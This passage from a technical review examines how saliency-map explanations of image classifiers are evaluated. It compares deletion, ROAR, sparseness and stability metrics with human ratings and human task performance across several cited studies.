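With black fill, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, both were clearly better than random. The fill also changed which method came first, but this may be chance because the top two were very close under both black fill and attention masking. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for stronger models.

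Photographs show a similar problem. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert et al., 2023) scored 12 sets of maps with black, white and two kinds of random fill. It compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's τ, which without ties is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. When deletion removed single pixels, τ between two fills was sometimes below 0.2. At τ = 0.2, changing the fill reverses the order of about 26 of the 66 pairs. Rankings were much more stable when deletion removed square patches, with τ always above 0.85.

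Vandersmissen and Oramas concluded that the fill and patch size used in deletion and insertion affect the scores but have only a limited effect on the ranking. Rank correlations between versions with different settings were between 0.76 and 0.96. Since the studies disagree, it seems sensible to report results for several fills, as Stassin and colleagues recommend.

### Removal with retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced removal with retraining, known as ROAR, to distinguish accuracy lost because evidence was removed from accuracy lost because the altered images look unlike the training images. Researchers make a map for every image in the dataset, remove a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels, and train a new network on what is left. Images with missing pixels are then no longer unusual inputs for the new network. If its accuracy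 is still much lower than the original network's, the missing pixels probably held important information. The 2018 experiments used five trained networks for each combination of method and share of pixels, so ROAR requires a lot of computation.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP chose which pixels to remove from small photographs, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, but smooth maps may have an advantage. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

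ROAR can also mislead when two features carry the same information, because accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Suppose huskies in the training photographs always stand in snow and the original network uses only the snow. A correct map would lead the researchers to remove the snow, but the new network could learn to recognise the dog and be just as accurate. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, removing a husky's pixels leaves a husky-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise.

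ROAR also gives one result for a whole method and cannot score a single map, so it cannot substitute for eval_H, the human ranking of one explanation. It can only be compared with people's average opinion of a method.

### Simplicity and stability

Sparseness measures how far a map concentrates its importance on a few pixels. It usually means the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If the d values are non-negative and sorted from smallest to largest,

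G = Σₖ (2k − d − 1)vₖ / (d Σₖ vₖ)

G is 0 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if one pixel out of many has all the importance. A related metric, complexity, is the entropy of the importance shares, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is pixel k's share of the total. Lower complexity means a simpler map. Gomez and colleagues calculate a measure they call sparsity by rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 and dividing its maximum by its mean.

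All three distinguish the two versions of map A that deletion scores identically:

| | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sparseness (Gini) | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| Sparsity (maximum/mean) | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Using these metrics as proxies for human rankings assumes that people find a focused map easier to understand. Gomez and colleagues suggest this but leave testing it to future user studies. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* gives some reason to doubt it, since its participants were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. None of the three formulas includes the network, so a map that highlights a single pixel of sky would score very well even if the network ignored that pixel.

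Maximum sensitivity, or max-sensitivity, measures stability. It is the largest change in the map E when the image x changes by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

A lower score is better, on the assumption that people expect two nearly identical photographs to have nearly identical explanations. Researchers can't try every slightly altered image x′, so they draw some at random and take the largest change they find in the explanation, which may be well below the true maximum. Stassin and colleagues used only ten draws per image, but measuring average sensitivity, a similar metric, still took about 22 hours for one explanation method.

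*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that scores are hard to compare between methods whose values have different ranges. If one method's values are ten times as large as another's, the changes in its maps will be too, unless the researchers rescale the maps first. A map may also rightly change because the network itself reacts strongly to the change in the image. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which proposed the metric, acknowledges that lowering sensitivity too far could push an explanation towards an empty one, identical for every image. Moderate smoothing seems safer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2019 paper proved that, under certain conditions, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity without making infidelity worse.

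### Consistency

Researchers have no correct maps to test the metrics against, but they can check whether a metric gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods from psychological testing for this. They scored four explanation methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. One of their metrics was a close relative of deletion, the area over the perturbation curve:

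AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σₖ (c₀ − cₖ)

L is the number of steps, and a higher score is better. In the four-region example, map A scores (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.85)/5 = 0.55.

They first treated each photograph as a rater that ranks the methods, and measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha. The highest alpha for any version of any metric was 0.48, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods, the highest value was 0.37. With agreement this low, a method's average score is a poor guide to which map is best for a particular image. This doesn't prove that a metric is wrong, because the best method might really differ from photograph to photograph.

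Tomsett and colleagues then removed pixels starting with the least important, in which case a good map should keep the class score high. This almost reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector was among the best. Edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those areas removes little information. Faithfulness, the metric that changes one pixel at a time, had rank correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with ordinary AOPC. These results all come from a single small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

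Fresz and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their mosaic metrics and got better results. On mosaics from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, alpha was between 0.49 and 0.85. The metrics still disagreed about which methods were best. B-cos networks, which produce their own maps, had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because their maps contain hardly any negative values. High consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a metric that always ranked the edge detector first would have perfect agreement on first place.

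### Worthless explanations

A faithfulness metric should give low scores to explanations that have nothing to do with the network. Stassin and colleagues tested this with nine real methods and three dummy explanations: random noise, an edge detector, and a round blob in the centre of every image. They used 14 metrics to score explanations for two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and for a third network on 2,000 smaller photographs.

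No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies low. Deletion gave random noise a good rank on ResNet50, both with single pixels and with patches. Another metric, which checks how often the class score rises as more important pixels appear, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another. Unlike random noise, the blob arguably has some value, since the object is often in the middle and the network may well rely on it.

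The blob ranked first on max-sensitivity, as the definition implies, because it never changes. Another stability metric, the local Lipschitz estimate, ranked the edge detector among the best, although its output changes with the image. The simplicity metrics ranked the large blob poorly, as expected. Sparseness and complexity ranked the methods almost identically (τ of at least 0.94), so reporting both adds little.

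### Damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used a different test with a known answer. They deliberately damaged an explanation and checked whether each metric ranked the intact version higher. They worked with tables of data, not images, and their explanations were curves showing how each feature, such as a person's age, affects a model's prediction. They damaged the curves by adding random noise or by shuffling each curve's values, so that the effect of one age might be assigned to another.

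The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation higher, averaged over 13 datasets. Guessing would give 0.50. The light noise was half the size of a curve's own variation, and the heavy noise was twice its size. "Rebuilt predictions" is the researchers' own metric, which measures how well the sum of the curves reproduces the model's output on new data.

| Metric | Light noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
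|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation the better score. Noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features at random, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Infidelity worked on noisy explanations but failed on shuffled curves. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this failure to the metric's dependence on the size of the values, which shuffling doesn't change.

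The good result for faithfulness correlation may not carry over to saliency maps. Replacing a person's age in a table with the average age still leaves a fairly normal record, but a photograph with random pixels blacked out is unlike anything the network was trained on. In Stassin and colleagues' test on photographs, faithfulness correlation did not reliably rank the dummy explanations low. Max-sensitivity did well on the damaged curves, but it would give a perfect score to an explanation that never changes.

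## Automatic metrics compared with people's ratings

An automatic metric can replace people's ratings only if it gives good scores to the explanations people rate highly. Researchers in text generation have often checked their metrics this way, but *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) found only a few studies that did so for explanations. The available studies mostly found weak agreement between metrics and ratings, though some measures of stability and some comparisons with human-drawn masks agreed more closely.

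### PASTA's ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues compared PASTA's 1-to-5 ratings of saliency maps with measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. They left out explanations that use named concepts because those explanations do not score pixels.

Their faithfulness measure combines two tests. Altering the pixels that a map marks as unimportant should barely change the network's confidence, and altering the important ones should change it a lot. The researchers altered pixels in four ways, including painting them black and using ROAD, which fills them with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. They measured stability with max-sensitivity and simplicity with sparseness.

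The table gives the Spearman correlation of each metric with the answers to each question:

| What raters judged | Faithfulness, black | Faithfulness, ROAD | Max-sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether it matches their own explanation | 0.077 | −0.047 | −0.326 | −0.134 |
| 2. Whether they can trust it | 0.075 | −0.044 | −0.323 | −0.131 |
| 3. Whether it is easy to understand | 0.065 | 0.003 | −0.193 | −0.075 |
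| 4. Whether anyone could understand it | 0.062 | −0.008 | −0.201 | −0.073 |
| 5. How much it changes after a light alteration | −0.028 | 0.003 | 0.169 | −0.087 |
| 6. How much it changes after a strong alteration | −0.031 | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.073 |

Max-sensitivity has the strongest correlations with people's ratings. A high score means an unstable map, so the correlation of −0.326 on question 1 means that raters tended to prefer stable maps, but the relation is weak. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and there are no ties, the more stable of two randomly chosen maps would have the higher rating about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

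Max-sensitivity did worse on questions 5 and 6, even though these questions are about change. The signs were as expected, since raters saw slightly more change in the maps that the metric scored as unstable. But the metric measures the largest change after adding random noise to the image, while raters saw alterations such as cropping, blurring and lower brightness. A map can easily stay stable under noise and change under these other alterations, or the reverse.

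Stability might not fully explain the correlation on question 1 either. The researchers did not normalize max-sensitivity, so it penalizes methods whose maps contain larger numbers. If raters also disliked those methods, the metric would appear to predict the ratings. Calculating the correlation within each method would show how much of it remains.

Faithfulness was almost unrelated to the ratings, and the sign of the correlation depended on how the researchers altered the pixels. When they replaced pixels with random noise, every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.03. Many of the faithfulness correlations are statistically significant because there were so many maps. For example, the correlation of 0.077 on question 1 has a p-value of about 10⁻²³, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between two maps. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that ratings and faithfulness metrics measure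 different aspects of an explanation. They add that this fits the results of *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021), which measured people's performance rather than their opinions.

Raters slightly preferred maps with lower sparseness, which spread importance over more of the image. Concentrated maps did slightly worse even on question 3, which was about ease of understanding.

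The researchers also asked 15 of the raters to draw boxes around the parts of each image that supported the label, and added up the importance each map placed inside and outside the boxes. The total outside correlated somewhat with the answers to questions 1 to 4, but the total inside did not. The lack of correlation inside the boxes seems to count against localization metrics, which reward importance inside such a box, but the share of importance inside would be a fairer test, because a map that is bright everywhere also has a large total inside the box.

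### Masks drawn by people

Localization did better in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021). The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker rated 14 maps from 1 to 10 on how well the AI was explaining the cat or dog. The researchers discarded the first four ratings as practice.

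They compared the ratings with two kinds of mask. One was an ordinary outline of the animal, in which every pixel counts equally. For the other, ten people per photograph marked the areas they found most relevant to the label, and a pixel's value depended on how many people had marked it. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, had already scored LIME against such masks, but did not collect ratings to check them. People only have to draw each mask once, and a computer can then score any number of maps against it.

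The score is 1 minus the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between map and mask over all pixels. Suppose a husky's face fills 10% of a photograph and its body 30%, and a map marks only the face. If the mask is the dog's outline, with every pixel inside it set to 1, the map misses the whole body, so the error is 0.30 and the score is 0.70. If the annotators' mask gives the face a value of 1 and the body only 0.2, the error is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the score is 0.94.

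The correlation with people's ratings was 0.268 for the outlines and 0.428 for the annotators' masks. The two scores had a correlation of 0.896 with each other, which makes it more likely that the gap between their correlations with ratings is real. Mohseni and colleagues observed that annotators tended to select the faces of living things, and suggest that raters also look for certain key parts. The reported p-values are puzzling, because the larger correlation has the larger p-value although both should come from the same photographs. Even the lower correlation with ratings is well above any that PASTA found for faithfulness.

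The annotators' masks work better as a proxy for people's ratings, probably because they record what people expect to see. For the same reason, they provide no more evidence about the network than the ratings do.

### Biases in the ratings

Mohseni and colleagues also looked into why ratings and masks disagreed. No worker rated any map below 3, even though several maps scored under 0.3 against both masks. Those maps had marked only one animal in photographs with more than one cat or dog. The workers may not have noticed the others, or may have thought that one animal was enough to explain the label. In the second case, the error would be in the mask rather than the rating.

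The researchers then had people rate LIME maps for the same photographs and network. LIME got lower ratings than Grad-CAM, and the relation between rating and error differed between the two methods. They took this as a sign of bias against LIME's blocky appearance. Two earlier studies cited by Kares and colleagues also found that people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. In PASTA, Grad-CAM beat LIME only on ResNet50, a convolutional network like the one Mohseni and colleagues used, so the preference may not extend to transformers.

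Workers also seemed more forgiving of maps that covered background than of maps that missed part of the animal. The slope of the line relating error to rating was −0.121 for the first kind of map and −0.306 for the second. Some of this difference could arise because the background errors were smaller overall. But the earlier graphical-perception study had a similar result, and the finding also fits the slight preference for spread-out maps in PASTA. Mean absolute error weights both mistakes equally, so a version that penalized missed pixels more heavily might track ratings better.

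### Whether people notice better scores

Researchers often present a higher metric score as an improvement. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested whether people could see such improvements. They used the same explanation method, the plain gradient, on three networks that they trained differently. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to fool the network. The third had adversarial training plus a filter that blurs the feature maps inside the network.

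The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They each rated 60 maps, three for each of 20 images, without knowing which network a map came from. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Where the table has two numbers, the first is for Fashion-MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10:

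| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: gives sufficient information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating: trust in the classification (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Sparseness | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Output instability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 2.33 | 13.12 / 2.55 | 11.77 / 2.54 |
| Faithfulness by ROAD | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
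| Network's accuracy | 89.9% / 90.9% | 79.9% / 80.5% | 80.3% / 80.8% |

The researchers also measured how similar each map stayed when they added noise to the image. Maps from the ordinary network were the least stable and those from the blurred one the most stable, which matches the order of people's ratings. Output instability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's class scores, ranked the ordinary network best, although people ranked it last.

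This is only weak evidence about the metrics. Bhusal and colleagues compared averages for three networks, which can be ordered in only six ways, so a metric has a one-in-six chance of matching people's order by luck. The maps being compared also explain different networks' decisions.

Still, people noticed the difference adversarial training made. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of participants found the map from the blurred network easiest to understand, 27% chose the map from the network with adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the ordinary network's map. Participants often called the ordinary maps too noisy and described those from adversarial training alone as sharper but incomplete.

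These comments may explain why sparser maps got higher ratings here but slightly lower ones in PASTA. A plain gradient map of an ordinary network is covered in specks, so making it sparser removes clutter. Most maps in PASTA are smoother, and making one sparser can remove part of the object. If so, people prefer an intermediate amount of detail, and a metric that always rewards sparser maps will work only for noisy ones.

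The trust ratings show the risk of using approval as the goal. Participants trusted the ordinary network's classifications least, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the two adversarially trained networks. Those two were much harder to fool with altered images, but participants saw only maps, so they could not have known about either difference.

By contrast, Guided Backpropagation had the best overall metric scores in the study by Kares and colleagues, but this advantage did not show up in participants' satisfaction or trust. The study may have missed a small difference, especially because no participant saw the methods side by side.

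### Counterfactual explanations

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether several metrics work better together, though it studied counterfactual explanations of decisions about tables of data rather than saliency maps. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, for example that a model would have classified a mushroom as edible if it had not smelled of fish.

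The researchers made 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They had 167 online participants rate the explanations on a four-point scale for perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each received about 24 sets of ratings. Answers to the five questions were closely related, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

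The seven metrics tested included the number of features changed, the size of the change, and how close the altered case is to real cases in the training data. Another, the trust score, measures whether the altered case lies closer to its new class than to any other. Across all 85 explanations, the trust score was the only metric that correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.307. The other six had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

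The results for single datasets were stronger but inconsistent:

| Dataset | Explanations | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for the number and size of changes and two other metrics |
| Obesity levels | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52 for the trust score and two other metrics |
| Heart disease | 25 | none significant |

Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But the direction is uncertain, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 "definitely no" on their scale, and they don't report reversing the scores. Without a reversal, the negative correlations would mean that people preferred larger changes. Some correlations may also be due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets give 126 tests, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if no metric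 were related to the ratings.

The researchers then tried to predict ratings from every possible combination of the seven metrics, 127 in all, with five types of statistical model. They measured success on explanations the model had not seen:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the mean. Linear regression averaged −1.25, so its squared error was more than twice that of guessing the mean. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but averaged −0.47. In one of the more favourable cases, predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best random forest reached 0.33 with three metrics. With more metrics, the best result was worse. The 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

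The study shows that reporting many metrics side by side doesn't guarantee that they capture what people think, though whether this holds for saliency maps is an open question. It doesn't prove that combining metrics can never work, because these models could easily have overfitted with so few explanations.

### Good agreement on brain scans

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven metrics on eight explanation methods, using brain MRI scans from two large collections and several types of network. It compared the metrics with expert radiologists' judgements and with two measures of how the explanations related to brain anatomy. Many of the usual metrics had negligible correlation with these three sources of evidence, but robustness aligned strongly with all of them.

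The researchers tested robustness by training the same type of network several times from different random starting weights and checking whether the explanations stayed the same. Max-sensitivity measures something different. An explanation that recurs in every network probably reflects a pattern in the data, such as a brain region that shrinks with disease, rather than a quirk of one training run. Radiologists know which regions to expect, so it makes sense that they would favour such explanations.

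The same property makes robustness a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Suppose five husky classifiers start from different random weights, and three learn to rely on the dog and two on the snow. A faithful method should give different maps for the two groups, which would lower its robustness score. An edge detector would get a perfect score because its output doesn't depend on the network. Robustness may therefore approximate expert opinion well when the networks learn roughly what experts know, but poorly when a network has learned a shortcut.

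The result also might not hold for ordinary photographs. Brain scans are usually aligned so that the same region appears in the same place, and experts share detailed knowledge of what a disease looks like. Lay people rating a photograph of a husky have neither advantage. Robustness would be fairly easy to test on PASTA's images, since the ratings already exist and only the networks would need retraining.

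### Which metrics track which ratings

Stability has the broadest support of the metrics. It agreed somewhat with people's ratings in PASTA, in the comparison of training methods and on brain scans, though these studies measured different things. Stable maps also tend to be smooth, so people may just prefer smooth maps. Researchers could test this by blurring existing maps and having people rate the originals and the blurred versions.

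The table compares the main saliency-map results on photographs, using the same approximate conversion as for max-sensitivity above. The last column shows how often the map with the better metric score would also be the one with the higher rating:

| Metric | What people rated | Correlation | Same preference as raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with areas people marked | How well the map explains the object | 0.43 | 64% |
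| Max-sensitivity | Whether it matches their own explanation | −0.33 | 61% |
| Match with the object's outline | How well the map explains the object | 0.27 | 59% |
| Faithfulness, black | Whether it matches their own explanation | 0.08 | 53% |
| Sparseness | Whether it matches their own explanation | −0.13 | 46% |

The first and third rows come from one network and images of two kinds of animal, so their lead over the rest may not hold on more varied images. In PASTA, the metrics' agreement with ratings of trust is almost the same as their agreement with ratings of how well a map matches the rater's own explanation. Agreement is weaker on the other questions. Max-sensitivity, the best of PASTA's metrics, would pick the map that raters find easier to understand only about 56% of the time, and it does no better at predicting how much they think a map has changed.

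## Automatic metrics compared with what people can do

Researchers can measure how well people do a task with different maps, instead of asking what they think of the maps. This tests usefulness more strictly, since people may like a map but learn nothing from it. In the four main studies that compared people's performance with automatic metrics for image classifiers, the two mostly agreed poorly. The method that helped people most also varied by task.

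### Checking the network's label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether saliency maps help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph, the label the network ResNet-34 gave it, and the network's confidence in that label. They then judged whether the label was right. Of the 320 lay participants, 161 worked with ImageNet photographs and 159 with a harder set covering 120 dog breeds. The network had labeled a third of the photographs correctly and mislabeled the rest, half of which the researchers had slightly altered to fool it.

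Some participants got only the label and the confidence score. Others also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area of the image that gives the highest class score. A further group saw maps from a salient-object detector, a separate program that highlights whatever object stands out in a photograph and never consults the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The table shows how often each group was right:

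| Extra help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so a map with no information about the classifier was about as good as the real ones. On the dog breeds, participants shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than those shown no explanation or the map with no information about the classifier.

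The task makes this less surprising. Someone who can see that a bird is not a lorikeet can reject the label "lorikeet" without knowing anything about the network. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Photographs of real lorikeets help more because they show what the bird should look like. Experts seemed to benefit from them too. Six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for five who used Grad-CAM.

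About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dog breeds. Participants who saw the salient-object maps tended to reject labels more often, which raises accuracy when most labels are wrong, whether or not the participants understand the network better.

The researchers also estimated accuracy for a realistic mix of unaltered ImageNet photographs. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. So heatmaps may help in ordinary use, but the map that ignores the classifier also improved accuracy.

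The researchers took 150 correctly labeled photographs from each dataset and correlated each map's localization score with how often participants answered correctly when shown that map. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the Pearson correlation was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. In every other case it was between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

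Because all these labels were correct, the comparison tests only whether well-placed maps help people accept a correct label, not whether they help people catch a mistake. The accuracy figures for single maps were also rough because some maps had only a couple of viewers, and this pulls correlations towards zero. Still, many participants answered correctly even when the map missed the object, as one would expect if they relied mainly on the photograph.

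After a pilot, the researchers also dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP from the study because their maps were too noisy to be useful. A metric might identify such maps even if it can't rank the better ones, but this study couldn't test that.

### Learning to predict the network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a task that depends more on knowing how the network behaves. Participants studied photographs, each with the network's label and a saliency map. They then predicted the network's labels for new photographs shown without maps. An answer counted as right if it matched the network's label, even when that label was wrong. The researchers hid the maps during the test because a map could give away the label without teaching participants how the network works.

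They measured the benefit of the maps with a score called Utility:

Utility-K = P(ψ(K)(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ(0)(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's label for a new image x, and ψ(K)(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K examples with maps. ψ(0)(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without maps. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

Participants went through three rounds, each with five examples to study and seven new photographs to predict. In one of the tasks, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without maps, giving ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these ratios, which here is about their average, 1.34.

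The researchers collected data from 1,150 online participants, and the results for the three tasks cover 723 of them. One task repeated the husky and wolf experiment with a classifier that relied on the background. The classifier had mislabeled half of the photographs, so participants couldn't predict its labels just by telling huskies from wolves. Another task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had mislabeled.

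The table gives the Utility of each method. Gradient × Input multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel values. The last row is a control that maps what stands out in the photograph without using the network.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
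| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies and wolves but had the lowest score for foxes. The order of the six real methods almost reversed between these two tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.90. No method had a significant effect on the fox task, so the results show that a large benefit in one task may disappear in another, but they are not good evidence that Grad-CAM does harm.

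For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better. The results probably differ because the evidence differs in size. A blurry patch is enough to show that the network relies on the snow, but a leaf's useful features include its veins and edge, which need a finer map.

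The map that ignores the network did much worse than Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, but the two were about equal in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Such a control is a useful check on the task, because if people do as well with it as with Grad-CAM, their performance is weak evidence of what they have learned about the network.

### "Where" without "what"

Colin and colleagues compared Utility with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relation. For huskies and leaves, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Every method failed on the foxes, and poor deletion scores did not explain why.

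Deletion favours speckled maps for reasons that may have little to do with faithfulness, and people find it hard to learn a rule from specks. With only six methods per task, a few such maps could produce a negative relation, so the relation doesn't show that faithful maps are bad for people.

The researchers also tested whether simpler maps were more useful, measuring simplicity by how much JPEG could compress each map. For huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful. For leaves, the result was inconclusive, and simplicity did not explain the failure on foxes either.

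Their preferred explanation is that saliency maps show where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a map highlights a fox's ears, a viewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to their shape, colour or size. In the husky task, knowing where is nearly enough, because snow and grass look different. For two similar foxes, the map may mark the same part of both animals without helping the viewer.

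To test this idea, the researchers used LPIPS, a metric that approximates human judgements of similarity, to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. For the foxes, similarity was high with every method.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and images. Any other difference between the fox task and the other two could produce the same correlation. A better test would keep the network and method the same and vary only how alike the two classes look.

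### Recognizing a masked face

Biessmann and Refiano tested how well people could recognise an emotion in a partly hidden face. They describe the experiment more fully in an earlier version, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019). They took ten photographs of happy or angry faces and used three methods to rank the pixels by their importance to an emotion classifier. The 62 participants first saw the top 5% of pixels, then more in steps up to 60%. At each step they chose "happiness", "anger" or "I don't know".

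People did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. The methods differed most when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Once more than 45% were visible, everyone recognised the emotion with every method.

For the automatic metric, the researchers ran the classifier on the same masked photographs and measured the probability it gave to the correct emotion. This produced no stable ranking of the methods. Part of the reason may be that the classifier was inaccurate. With two possible answers, it was right only around 60% of the time, even when most of the face was visible. That is little better than guessing, which makes the metric noisy, so a more accurate classifier might have produced a clearer ranking.

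This task probably doesn't measure how well people understand the network. Participants named the emotion in the face and were scored against the real emotion, so they never had to predict the classifier's answer. Guided Backpropagation tends to mark edges, so its masks probably keep the outlines of the eyes and mouth, which are what a person needs to recognise a smile. An edge detector might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't include one.

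The measure of accuracy also seems to depend on how willing people were to answer. With the smallest masks, accuracy was as low as 20%. Guessing between two emotions would give 50%, so "I don't know" must have counted as a wrong answer. When 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible, participants shown Guided Backpropagation masks gave a definite answer almost twice as often as those shown plain gradient masks, which may explain some of Guided Backpropagation's lead.

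The same habit could explain why participants with Guided Backpropagation also gave the same wrong answer as the classifier more often. Biessmann and Refiano took this as a sign that intuitive explanations make people follow a model uncritically, but the screen they describe shows only the masked face and the three buttons, not the classifier's answer. With two emotions, agreeing with a classifier that is wrong just means being wrong, and people who answer more often will be both right and wrong more often.

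A newer study has the same problem. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, proposed a method that divides a photograph into nested shapes and estimates how much each contributed to the network's score. They masked photographs according to different explanations and asked participants to name the object. They call this "forward simulation", a term that normally means predicting the model's output. The 43 participants also chose the most interpretable of several maps shown side by side. The table includes the average metric scores on ImageNet:

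| Method | Named the object | Chosen as most interpretable | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% | 0.253 | 0.685 |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% | 0.126 | 0.876 |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% | 24.6% | 0.175 | 0.792 |

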